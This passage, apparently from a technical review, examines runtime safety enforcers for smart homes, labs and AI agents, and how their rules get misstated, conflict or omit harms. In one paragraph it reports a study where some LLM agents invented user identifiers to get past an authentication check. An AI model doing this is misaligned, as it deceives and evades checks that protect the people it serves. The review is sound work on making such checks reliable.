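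Kwon and colleagues decide what is too close using conformal prediction, which sets the margin from past prediction errors. In its basic form, with 99 past errors and an accepted failure rate of 5 percent, the margin is the 95th smallest error. If the next error comes from the same conditions as the earlier ones, it has at least a 95 percent chance of being within the margin. This guarantee may not hold after a sudden change, so they use a version that adjusts the margin as conditions change.

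In the reported tests on simulated robots, the method balanced performance and safety better than earlier methods did, including with hidden quantities that the training hadn't covered. But the theory bounds only the average rate of violations, so individual violations can still occur. For an enforcer that checks the nursery once a minute, a rate of 1 percent would mean about 14 minutes a day above the limit. That could be acceptable for humidity but not for a medicine pump, where one wrong dose may do permanent harm.

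### Checking whether reality still fits

A program can also test the model continuously by comparing the new state after each step with the states listed in the model for the last command. If the new state isn't among them, either the model or the record is wrong. A shield like the one Alshiekh and colleagues build already contains this test, since it enters the paradise state only after a new state contradicts the model. Connecting the paradise state to an alarm would take little extra work.

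Tools can generate some of these checks automatically. Feng and colleagues mention ModelPlex, which takes a model written in the logic they use and derives a program that checks a controller's decisions. They also mention earlier adaptive shields that work with a finite family of models. Such a shield could permit only commands that are safe in every model the observations haven't yet ruled out.

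The small tank shows two limits of these methods. One is that the first observation to contradict the model can come too late. When the level jumps from 0 to 3, a shield might switch at once to a model with an inflow of up to 3 units, but in that model an open valve is safe only up to level 2. Even if the shield sends "close" immediately, the tank may still reach level 6.

The other limit is that observations can't confirm a model that allows only a narrow range of behaviour. Suppose the family contains two tank models, one with an inflow of up to 2 units and one with up to 3. Years of readings of 1 and 2 units fit both, so the shield can never rule out the more dangerous model, but a single reading of 3 units rules out the safer one. In this family, observations can therefore only make the shield stricter. Feng and colleagues can relax their shield because they assume more about the train,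 in particular that θ and φ are constant and that the noise follows a known distribution.

Comparing predicted and measured temperatures is harder with real sensors. IoTSafe's predictions in the three-room apartment were wrong by 1.9°F on average, so an alarm for any difference would ring constantly. An alarm for differences above 5°F would ring less often, but by the time it rang, a nursery at 80°F could already be well above its limit.

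### Choosing what to change

The right response to an alarm or a prediction isn't always clear. Turning off the heater is an obvious response to a hot room, but when a window is likely to open while nobody is home, there may be several causes. *Better Safe than Sorry*, by Norris, Hussain and Tan, describes IoTArmor, a program that proposes fixes for violations predicted by another program. A fix can change device states, disable apps or both.

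In one example, the residents are at home, the window is closed and the heater is on. One app turns on the heater when the room is cold, and another opens the window when it is hot. A separate program estimates a 50 percent probability that the window will soon be open while nobody is home. Turning off the heater reduces this probability only to 46 percent, because the first app turns the heater back on. Also disabling that app reduces the probability to about 3 percent of its original value.

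IoTArmor ranks fixes by a cost, which is roughly

`(new probability / old probability) × number of changes × effect on the rest of the home`

with a minimum value for the first and last factors, so that a fix can't win simply by reducing one of them to zero. Without the minimum, the fix with only the heater costs about 0.92 × 1 × 0.23 = 0.21, and the one that also disables the app costs 0.03 × 2 × 0.39 = 0.02. The number of possible fixes grows quickly. If each of four devices can stay as it is or change to one of three other states, there are 4⁴ − 1 = 255 combinations, and evaluating one can take a second. IoTArmor therefore searches by changing one part of a fix at a time, and sometimes accepts a worse fix temporarily in order to find a better one later.

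To limit the search, IoTArmor looks through the home's history for device states that tend to come before others. These patterns are weaker evidence than IoTSafe's experiments. If the residents turn on the lights when they come home and the room then warms up because they are cooking, the history may suggest that the lights heat the room. IoTArmor's test would also accept about one in 20 unrelated pairs by chance. But IoTArmor needs no experiments with dangerous devices.

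Norris and colleagues tested IoTArmor on five months of data from a home with 40 apps and more than 10,000 events. They say in their introduction that it found valid fixes in every case across 12 policies, but they list nine policies when describing the experiment. Its proposals included the fix they judged best in a manual analysis more than 85 percent of the time, even at the longest prediction range.

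They also recreated some of the situations in the physical home and applied the proposed fixes by hand. No violation followed in any of the cases they tried, which covered six of the nine policies. The temperature sensor had failed, so they couldn't test the other three, which involved the heater and the temperature. Stored heat and slow reports matter most for those three policies.

Another test used data from a farm with sensors but no devices to control. IoTArmor's fixes came close to the ones the researchers had chosen by hand, but the researchers considered some changes that no farmer can make, such as more sunlight or a different wind.

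A person still has to apply every fix. Norris and colleagues rely on that person to notice harmful proposals, which can result from noisy or insufficient data. In many homes, software couldn't apply the fixes anyway, because a window may have a sensor but no motor to close it.

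## Writing the rules and the models

If the first four premises of the guarantee hold, the rules always hold. The fifth premise is that they are the right rules, meaning that at least one of them would be violated whenever the harm of concern is about to occur. An enforcer with complete coverage, a correct record and an accurate model can still let a burglar in if its rule about the front door is wrong.

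### One rule for a front door

"Lock the door when nobody is home" sounds simple. Mazhar and colleagues write it as "If Away Then FrontDoorLocked". They define its two predicates, the basic statements that make up a rule, by comparing stored values:

`Away = ( HomeMode.status == "Away" )`

`FrontDoorLocked = ( FrontDoorLock.status == "locked" )`

The first definition depends on the program that sets the home's mode. If that program counts the family's phones, it doesn't count a grandmother without one, and the mode changes to "away" when everyone else leaves. She opens the door by hand and goes out to the bins. The lock reports "unlocked", the enforcer sends "lock", and she can't get back in. When her daughter tries to unlock the door from work, the enforcer drops the command, as the rule requires.

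The other parts of the policy can go wrong too.

| What someone must supply | First version | A case it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of each predicate | "away" means that no family phone is in the house | A grandmother without a phone is at home |
| Rule | `always ( away → locked )` | The mode changes while the last person is still in the doorway |
| Exceptions | none | A cleaner arrives at noon with a valid code |
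| Priorities | none | The empty house catches fire, and another rule unlocks the doors |
| Corrective actions | drop "unlock", or send "lock" | The door is standing open, so the bolt closes on air |
| Environment model, for a shield | the bolt moves within a second | The lock's battery is low and the motor is slow |

A time bound would deal with the person in the doorway. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *EnvGuard*, collected requirements from people who used a smart home and a smart office every day, and one of these was that the door must be closed within a minute of everyone leaving. With the same delay for locking, and exceptions for smoke and for the cleaner, the rule becomes

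`always ( ( always[0, 1] away and not smoke and not cleaner_due ) → locked )`

Each exception needs its own definition and leaves a gap in the protection. If `cleaner_due` is true from noon to three every Tuesday, the door may stay unlocked for those three hours whether or not the cleaner comes. A false smoke alarm removes the protection altogether.

Describing the surroundings takes more work than writing one rule. Sun and colleagues' EnvGuard uses a description of what each device does to its surroundings, though it isn't a shield. The description records, for example, that opening the curtains brightens a room only if it is light outside. The office, with 74 devices and six spaces, needed 1,610 lines of configuration, and the home, with 78 devices and eight spaces, needed 1,654. Sun and colleagues regard writing them as a one-time task, although a new device would need new lines. The description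 is also coarse, since it divides quantities such as temperature into a few levels. A more cautious model makes a shield block more commands.

### Misstatements, conflicts and omissions

Premise 5 can fail in three ways:

- A misstatement is a formula that doesn't mean what its author intended. If the author writes `locked → away` instead of `away → locked`, the enforcer refuses to lock the door at night while the family is asleep, and lets an app unlock the empty house.
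- A conflict is a situation in which no state satisfies all the rules. With `away → locked` and `smoke → unlocked`, an empty burning house has no permitted position for the bolt.
- An omission is a harm that no rule covers. The owner wrote a rule for the front door and forgot the garage.

Rules are easy to misstate, and published rules contain several mistakes. *From Ideal to Real* (Li, Ban and colleagues, 2026) lists ten smart-home rules, each as an English sentence and as a formula in metric temporal logic. Its template turns "X must be on when Y and Z are true" into `always ( ( Y and Z ) → X )`. In one rule, the sentence requires the humidifier to be on when the humidity is above a threshold, but the formula requires it when the humidity is below one. The formula is surely the intended version. In another, the sentence requires the heater to be off when the temperature is above a threshold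 "and" no one is at home, but the formula has "or". In an empty house on a cold day, for example, only the formula requires the heater to be off, and the owner could want either version.

A third slip is in the brackets. The heating rule should apply when the residents are at home or asleep and the room is too cold. The printed condition has the form

`( home or asleep and cold ) → heater_on`

By the usual convention, "and" binds more tightly than "or", so this formula requires the heater to be on whenever the residents are home and awake, even in summer. The rule for the air conditioner has the same form. Another rule forbids running both devices together, so the rules permit no state while the mode is "home". The simulated home rarely broke the rules when it ran by itself, so the program presumably used the intended brackets.

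Predicates can go wrong in the same way. The researchers' instructions to a language model use 0 to mean "off" for most devices but "open" for a window. One of their formulas writes a closed window as `Window = off`. If someone combined the two conventions, the rule would open the windows of an empty house.

Templates don't remove the problem if the template itself contains a slip. One of EnvGuard's templates is "[effect] should last more than [time]", and the printed translation is

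`always ( on → always[0, t] on )`

Here the inner "always" looks forward in time. If the device is on now, it has to be on throughout the next t minutes. At the end of that period it is still on, so the rule requires another t minutes, and then another. Taken literally, the device may never be switched off. A correct formula would apply only at the moment the device comes on:

`always ( ( on and previously not on ) → always[0, t] on )`

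EnvGuard starts a timer when a condition becomes true, so the program may well behave as intended. None of the 20 requirements in EnvGuard's evaluation used this version of the template.

### What a consistency check can find

Maverick's policy analyser tests four conditions before a policy goes into use:

1. Each rule permits at least one state.
2. Each rule forbids at least one state.
3. All the rules together permit at least one state.
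4. All the rules together forbid at least one state.

Conditions 2 and 3 would be enough. A state that satisfies the whole policy satisfies each rule in it, so condition 3 implies condition 1. A state that breaks one rule breaks the policy, so condition 2 implies condition 4. Testing the rules individually still helps to locate a fault.

The tests find a misstatement only if it makes a rule trivial. A rule that allows the door to be locked or unlocked when nobody is home forbids nothing, so it fails condition 2. The reversed rule, `locked → away`, passes because it permits some states and forbids others, and the analyser has no information about which ones the author meant.

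They also find only the most complete kind of conflict. The table shows what the door rule and the fire rule permit together.

| Situation | Permitted position of the bolt |
|---|---|
| Someone home, no smoke | either |
| Nobody home, no smoke | locked |
| Someone home, smoke | unlocked |
| Nobody home, smoke | none |

Condition 3 holds because the first three rows each contain a permitted state. The analyser's separate test of corrective actions might not find the conflict either, because it requires only at least one path back to a safe state, which exists if the smoke clears. Until then, Maverick would probably lock and unlock the door repeatedly, because each correction breaks the other rule and corrections do not go through the check.

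A stronger test would be

`for every situation e there is a device setting c such that all rules hold in (e, c)`

where e covers everything the enforcer can't control, such as smoke and whether anyone is home. This test finds the last row of the table, and it would also find the misplaced brackets, since no setting of the heater and air conditioner satisfies those three rules while the mode is "home". It is premise 4 for a single step, on the assumption that the enforcer can set every device as it likes. Somebody still has to decide which rule takes priority. If fire does, the door rule becomes `( away and not smoke ) → locked`.

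Corrective actions can be misstated too. In the policy that Mazhar and colleagues print for their evaluation, the correction for an unlocked door in an empty home is "unlock". This must be a misprint, because Maverick locked the door in their physical test. But the analyser might have accepted it, because even with the door left unlocked, the system can return to a safe state if a resident comes home.

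EnvGuard handles conflicts while the system runs. Before it carries out a correction, it checks whether the correction would break another rule. If every available correction would, it notifies the user. In the burning house, the owner would get a phone message. During the office trial, EnvGuard couldn't correct one violation, poor air in a corridor that had no device for improving it. Sun and colleagues point out that the analysis before installation could have warned of this in time for someone to buy an air purifier.

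### Harms that no rule covers

Testing the rules alone can't reveal a missing rule, because the harm it would prevent doesn't appear in them. That harm may not appear in the device states either, for example when a stranger has already walked in, so finding omissions requires another source of information.

Simulation is one possible source. *From Ideal to Real* describes a simulated one-room home with seven devices and outdoor weather recorded between 2018 and 2023. Every 30 simulated minutes, a language model acting as a resident set the devices, and a program checked the ten rules every minute. The home broke only four of the rules without these residents, but adding them made violations of every rule more frequent, especially the rules on temperature range, humidity range and keeping windows closed when the home is empty.

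The models, Vicuna and Llama 2, date from 2023, and nobody compared their choices with those of real residents. More fundamentally, the program checked only for violations of the ten rules. None of those rules mentions the coffee machine, one of the seven devices, so a resident could leave it on all day in an empty house without a violation. Maverick's policy does include a rule about coffee makers. Comparing one's rules with a list others wrote for a similar home is an easy way to find such omissions.

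Incidents are another source, though an expensive one, and agents can produce them quickly. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, describes an experiment in which agents carried out transactions for customers. The enforcer blocked up to 94 percent of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks both safely and correctly. Some agents invented user identifiers to get past an authentication check. This was a single study of software services, but it supports the earlier concern that an agent blocked from opening the front door may open the garage instead.

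### How well people write rules

EnvGuard's interface is meant for people who don't know temporal logic. It offers eight templates, such as "[event/action] should never happen under [state]" or "[effect] should always be executed within [time] of entering [state]", and the user fills in the blanks by choosing from lists. Four concern a single moment and four concern timing.

Users can fill some gaps with an effect instead of a device. A user can require "more brightness in the laboratory" whenever someone is there, and EnvGuard expands this to "the lamp is on, or the curtains are open and it is not dark outside". A rule that named only the lamp would fail on a sunny day when the curtains were open and the lamp was off. The expansion depends on the 1,600 lines of configuration, which an expert has to write first.

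Sun and colleagues asked 21 software engineering students to express 20 requirements with the templates, ten for the office and ten for the home. Four experts checked the resulting 420 rules and found 29 that didn't match their requirements.

| Rules about | Written | Wrong | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| a single moment | 210 | 8 | 3.8% |
| timing | 210 | 21 | 10.0% |

Most of the errors came from misunderstanding when a violation begins. One requirement was to purify the air in an occupied room within ten minutes of the air quality becoming low. Four students started the ten minutes whenever the air was bad, even if the room was empty.

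The 7 percent error rate amounts to an average of 1.4 wrong rules in each student's set of 20, even under favourable conditions. The participants studied software engineering, knew the rooms, had a tutorial with test questions and, most importantly, received the requirements in clear sentences. Because they did not have to think of the rules themselves, the study measured misstatements but could not measure omissions. The eight students who had developed similar applications were hardly faster than the other 13. Students did get faster with practice, taking seven or eight minutes for the first rule and about one for the last.

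In a second study, Sun and colleagues described violations in an office and a home to 89 students and asked what corrective actions the system should take.

| Preferred response | Rules about a single moment | Rules about timing |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the action and use another with the same effect | 54.9% | 2.8% |
| Change something else in the surroundings | 25.0% | 28.4% |
| Stop or undo the action | 18.1% | 65.9% |

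According to the researchers, a person who breaks a rule about a single moment usually wants something and has overlooked a side effect, such as when they open a window for fresh air while it is raining. The researchers attribute most timing violations to forgotten devices. For example, someone who leaves a humidifier on for two hours has probably forgotten about it.

For rules about a single moment, most people preferred a substitute for the blocked action, which an enforcer that can only allow or deny commands can't provide. But choosing a substitute requires guessing why the person wanted the original action. In one of the paper's examples, EnvGuard closes the window and turns on the humidifier and the air purifier, because its configuration lists humidity and clean air as effects of an open window. Someone who only wanted to cool the room would get a more humid room instead. In a third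 study, the 21 students approved of 388 of the 420 responses that EnvGuard had chosen, and most of those who disagreed wanted one of the other strategies.

Corrections matter more than refusals in daily use. During 14 days in the office and the home, experts labelled 578 violations of the 20 requirements, and apps caused only 33 of them. People and changes in the surroundings caused the rest, so in most cases there was no app command to refuse. EnvGuard detected all 578 violations, while AutoTap, an earlier system that analyses correlations between devices, detected 377. Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to AutoTap's lack of a model linking devices to their surroundings. However, they set up the comparison themselves and used requirements that suited EnvGuard's templates.

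### Learning rules from examples

Maverick includes a tool that derives formulas from examples, which could help people who find it easier to recognise a bad outcome than to write a formula. The user supplies good traces, bad traces and the predicates to use, and the tool searches for rules that hold in every good trace and fail in every bad one.

Many rules can fit the same examples. Suppose the user supplies two traces:

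- good: lock door, television off, lights off, leave
- bad: unlock door, television off, lights off, leave

Both of the following rules separate them.

`always ( leave → ( (not unlock) since lock ) )`

`always ( leave → previously previously previously lock )`

The first rule is sensible. The second requires someone to have locked the door exactly three steps before leaving, so it fails if a resident stops to turn off another lamp.

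When Mazhar and colleagues used natural traces, which came from a statistical model of home activity, several unrelated events separated the unlocking from the departure. The tool produced rules that required the door to be locked a fixed number of events before the user left. With short handwritten traces, it produced the general rule. More varied bad examples also helped. But to write a trace that contains only the relevant events, someone must already know which events are relevant, and that is a large part of writing the rule.

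The researchers tried the tool on three of the eight rules in their policy. It gave six candidates for each rule, and they picked one. They wrote the remaining five rules themselves. They left a study with ordinary users to future work, so nobody knows how often a homeowner would pick the right candidate.

LogicGuard, which Dantas and colleagues describe in their survey, learns rules from an agent's own behaviour. One language model acts, and a second examines complete runs and proposes constraints in linear temporal logic, which the first receives in plain language. The system did better than two earlier methods at mining diamonds in the game *Minecraft*. The second model may propose a rule that no person thought of, but only after the agent has made the mistake, which is harmless in a game or simulator but not with a medicine pump. According to the survey, deriving rules automatically from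 demonstrations or regulations is still at an early stage.

### From laboratory manuals to guards

In a laboratory, many of the rules already exist in plain language, in safety manuals and on chemical labels. Yang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LabGuard*, use a language model to turn such sentences into checks on a laboratory robot. For the rule against mixing hydrochloric acid with sodium hypochlorite, the active ingredient of bleach, the model should produce a record with six entries:

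- type of rule: chemical incompatibility
- substances: hydrochloric acid and sodium hypochlorite
- actions: pour, transfer, mix
- condition: the receiving container must not already hold an incompatible substance
- severity: high
- response: block

A second program uses the type to choose a ready-made check and fills in the details. If the robot is about to pour acid into a container that holds bleach, the guard blocks the action. The language model isn't involved in this step, so it can make errors only when it translates the rule. A person can inspect the record before the robot starts.

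Yang and colleagues trained the model on rules from three kinds of source and tested it on a fourth. On average, the system identified actions fairly well, with an F1 score of 79.4 out of 100, but only 23.1 percent of its conditions matched the correct ones exactly. That figure may understate the system's safety, because the ready-made checks contain most of the logic, and a guard can work with an imperfect condition as long as it has the right type, substances and actions.

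A test with 70 scripted unsafe scenarios distinguishes misstatements from omissions. The figures are for the complete system, trained with rules from every kind of source.

| Result | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| Caught | 41 |
| Missed because of translation errors | 13 |
| Missed even with correct translations | 16 |

The last group includes reactions that give off heat, and LabGuard has no type of check for these. It would therefore miss nearly a quarter of the scenarios even if every translation were perfect. The incompatibility check uses a list of substances that must not be mixed and allows any pair not on the list. With correct translations, the guards raised false alarms in four of 30 safe scenarios.

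Yang and colleagues also report that LabGuard reduced unsafe events from 39.5 to 23.8 percent. Both figures come from runs with guards. An untrained language model translated the rules for the first, and the complete system translated them for the second, so the drop shows the value of better translation but doesn't measure the effect of having guards. All the tests were run in simulation.

### Translation by general language models

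*Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest measurement of the difference between well-formed and correct translations. The models it tested had to turn descriptions such as "make a tower of three blocks" into PDDL, a language that specifies a starting state and a goal for a planning program. PDDL is not a temporal logic, and the tasks came from three standard planning domains, so the results don't apply directly to safety rules.

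Checking the answers was itself difficult because many different texts can express the same problem. The researchers' program turns each text into a graph of objects and relations, adds every fact that must be true whenever the goal is reached, and tests whether the two graphs have the same structure. For GPT-4o, a model from 2024, the results were:

| Property of the translation | Share |
|---|---|
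| Follows the grammar of PDDL | 96.1% |
| A planner can solve it | 94.4% |
| Describes the intended problem | 24.8% |

About 70 percent of the translations therefore described the wrong problem, but one that could be solved. Running the planner would not have exposed these errors, just as installing `locked → away` produces no error message. Dantas and colleagues report 34.2 percent for the best model with extra training on the task. Newer models may do much better, but the distinction between the second and third rows will remain.

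For translation into temporal logic, the survey reports a similar pattern with less precise numbers. More than 90 percent of formulas are well formed, but fewer have the intended meaning. Breaking long requirements into parts and asking the user about ambiguous phrases both reduce errors, but neither eliminates them. The survey found no study with an error rate below 10 percent for open-ended tasks, though this is weaker evidence than a measured rate above 10 percent. Dantas and colleagues also give seven of their nine main conclusions the lowest grade of certainty.

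### Checking instead of writing

Language models reduce the work of writing rules. An owner can type a sentence instead of learning what the temporal operator "since" means, and a laboratory can convert a manual with hundreds of rules into formal ones. The fair comparison is with rules written by people, because people also make mistakes, including the researchers who publish in this field.

An author who uses a language model to write formulas still has to check them. If one formula in ten is wrong and the errors are independent, a policy with 20 rules has two wrong ones on average and only a 12 percent chance of having none. The enforcer will apply the wrong rules as reliably as the right ones. Owners who used a language model because they couldn't read formulas will struggle to find the errors by reading them.

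Concrete situations should be easier to judge. Suppose a model proposes both versions of the door rule. A program can look for states where the two give different verdicts:

| Situation | `away → locked` | `locked → away` |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody home, door unlocked | forbidden | permitted |
| Someone home, door locked | permitted | forbidden |

It can then ask the owner, "May the door be locked while you are at home?" The answer eliminates one of the candidates, and the owner never sees a formula. Maverick's six candidates would suit this method well. Rules about the past would require questions about short sequences of events, which are harder to judge, and the students made most of their mistakes on timing. The method also fails if all the candidates share an error.

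Questions of this kind can correct misstatements, and a program could also generate them for conflicts, such as "If the house is empty and on fire, should the door be locked?" They are much less useful for finding omissions, because the program can only ask about variables it already has. In the home that counts phones, the owner could answer every question about modes and bolts correctly and the grandmother would still be locked out, because no variable represents her. A language model might suggest further cases, but none of these studies measured how well it would do so.
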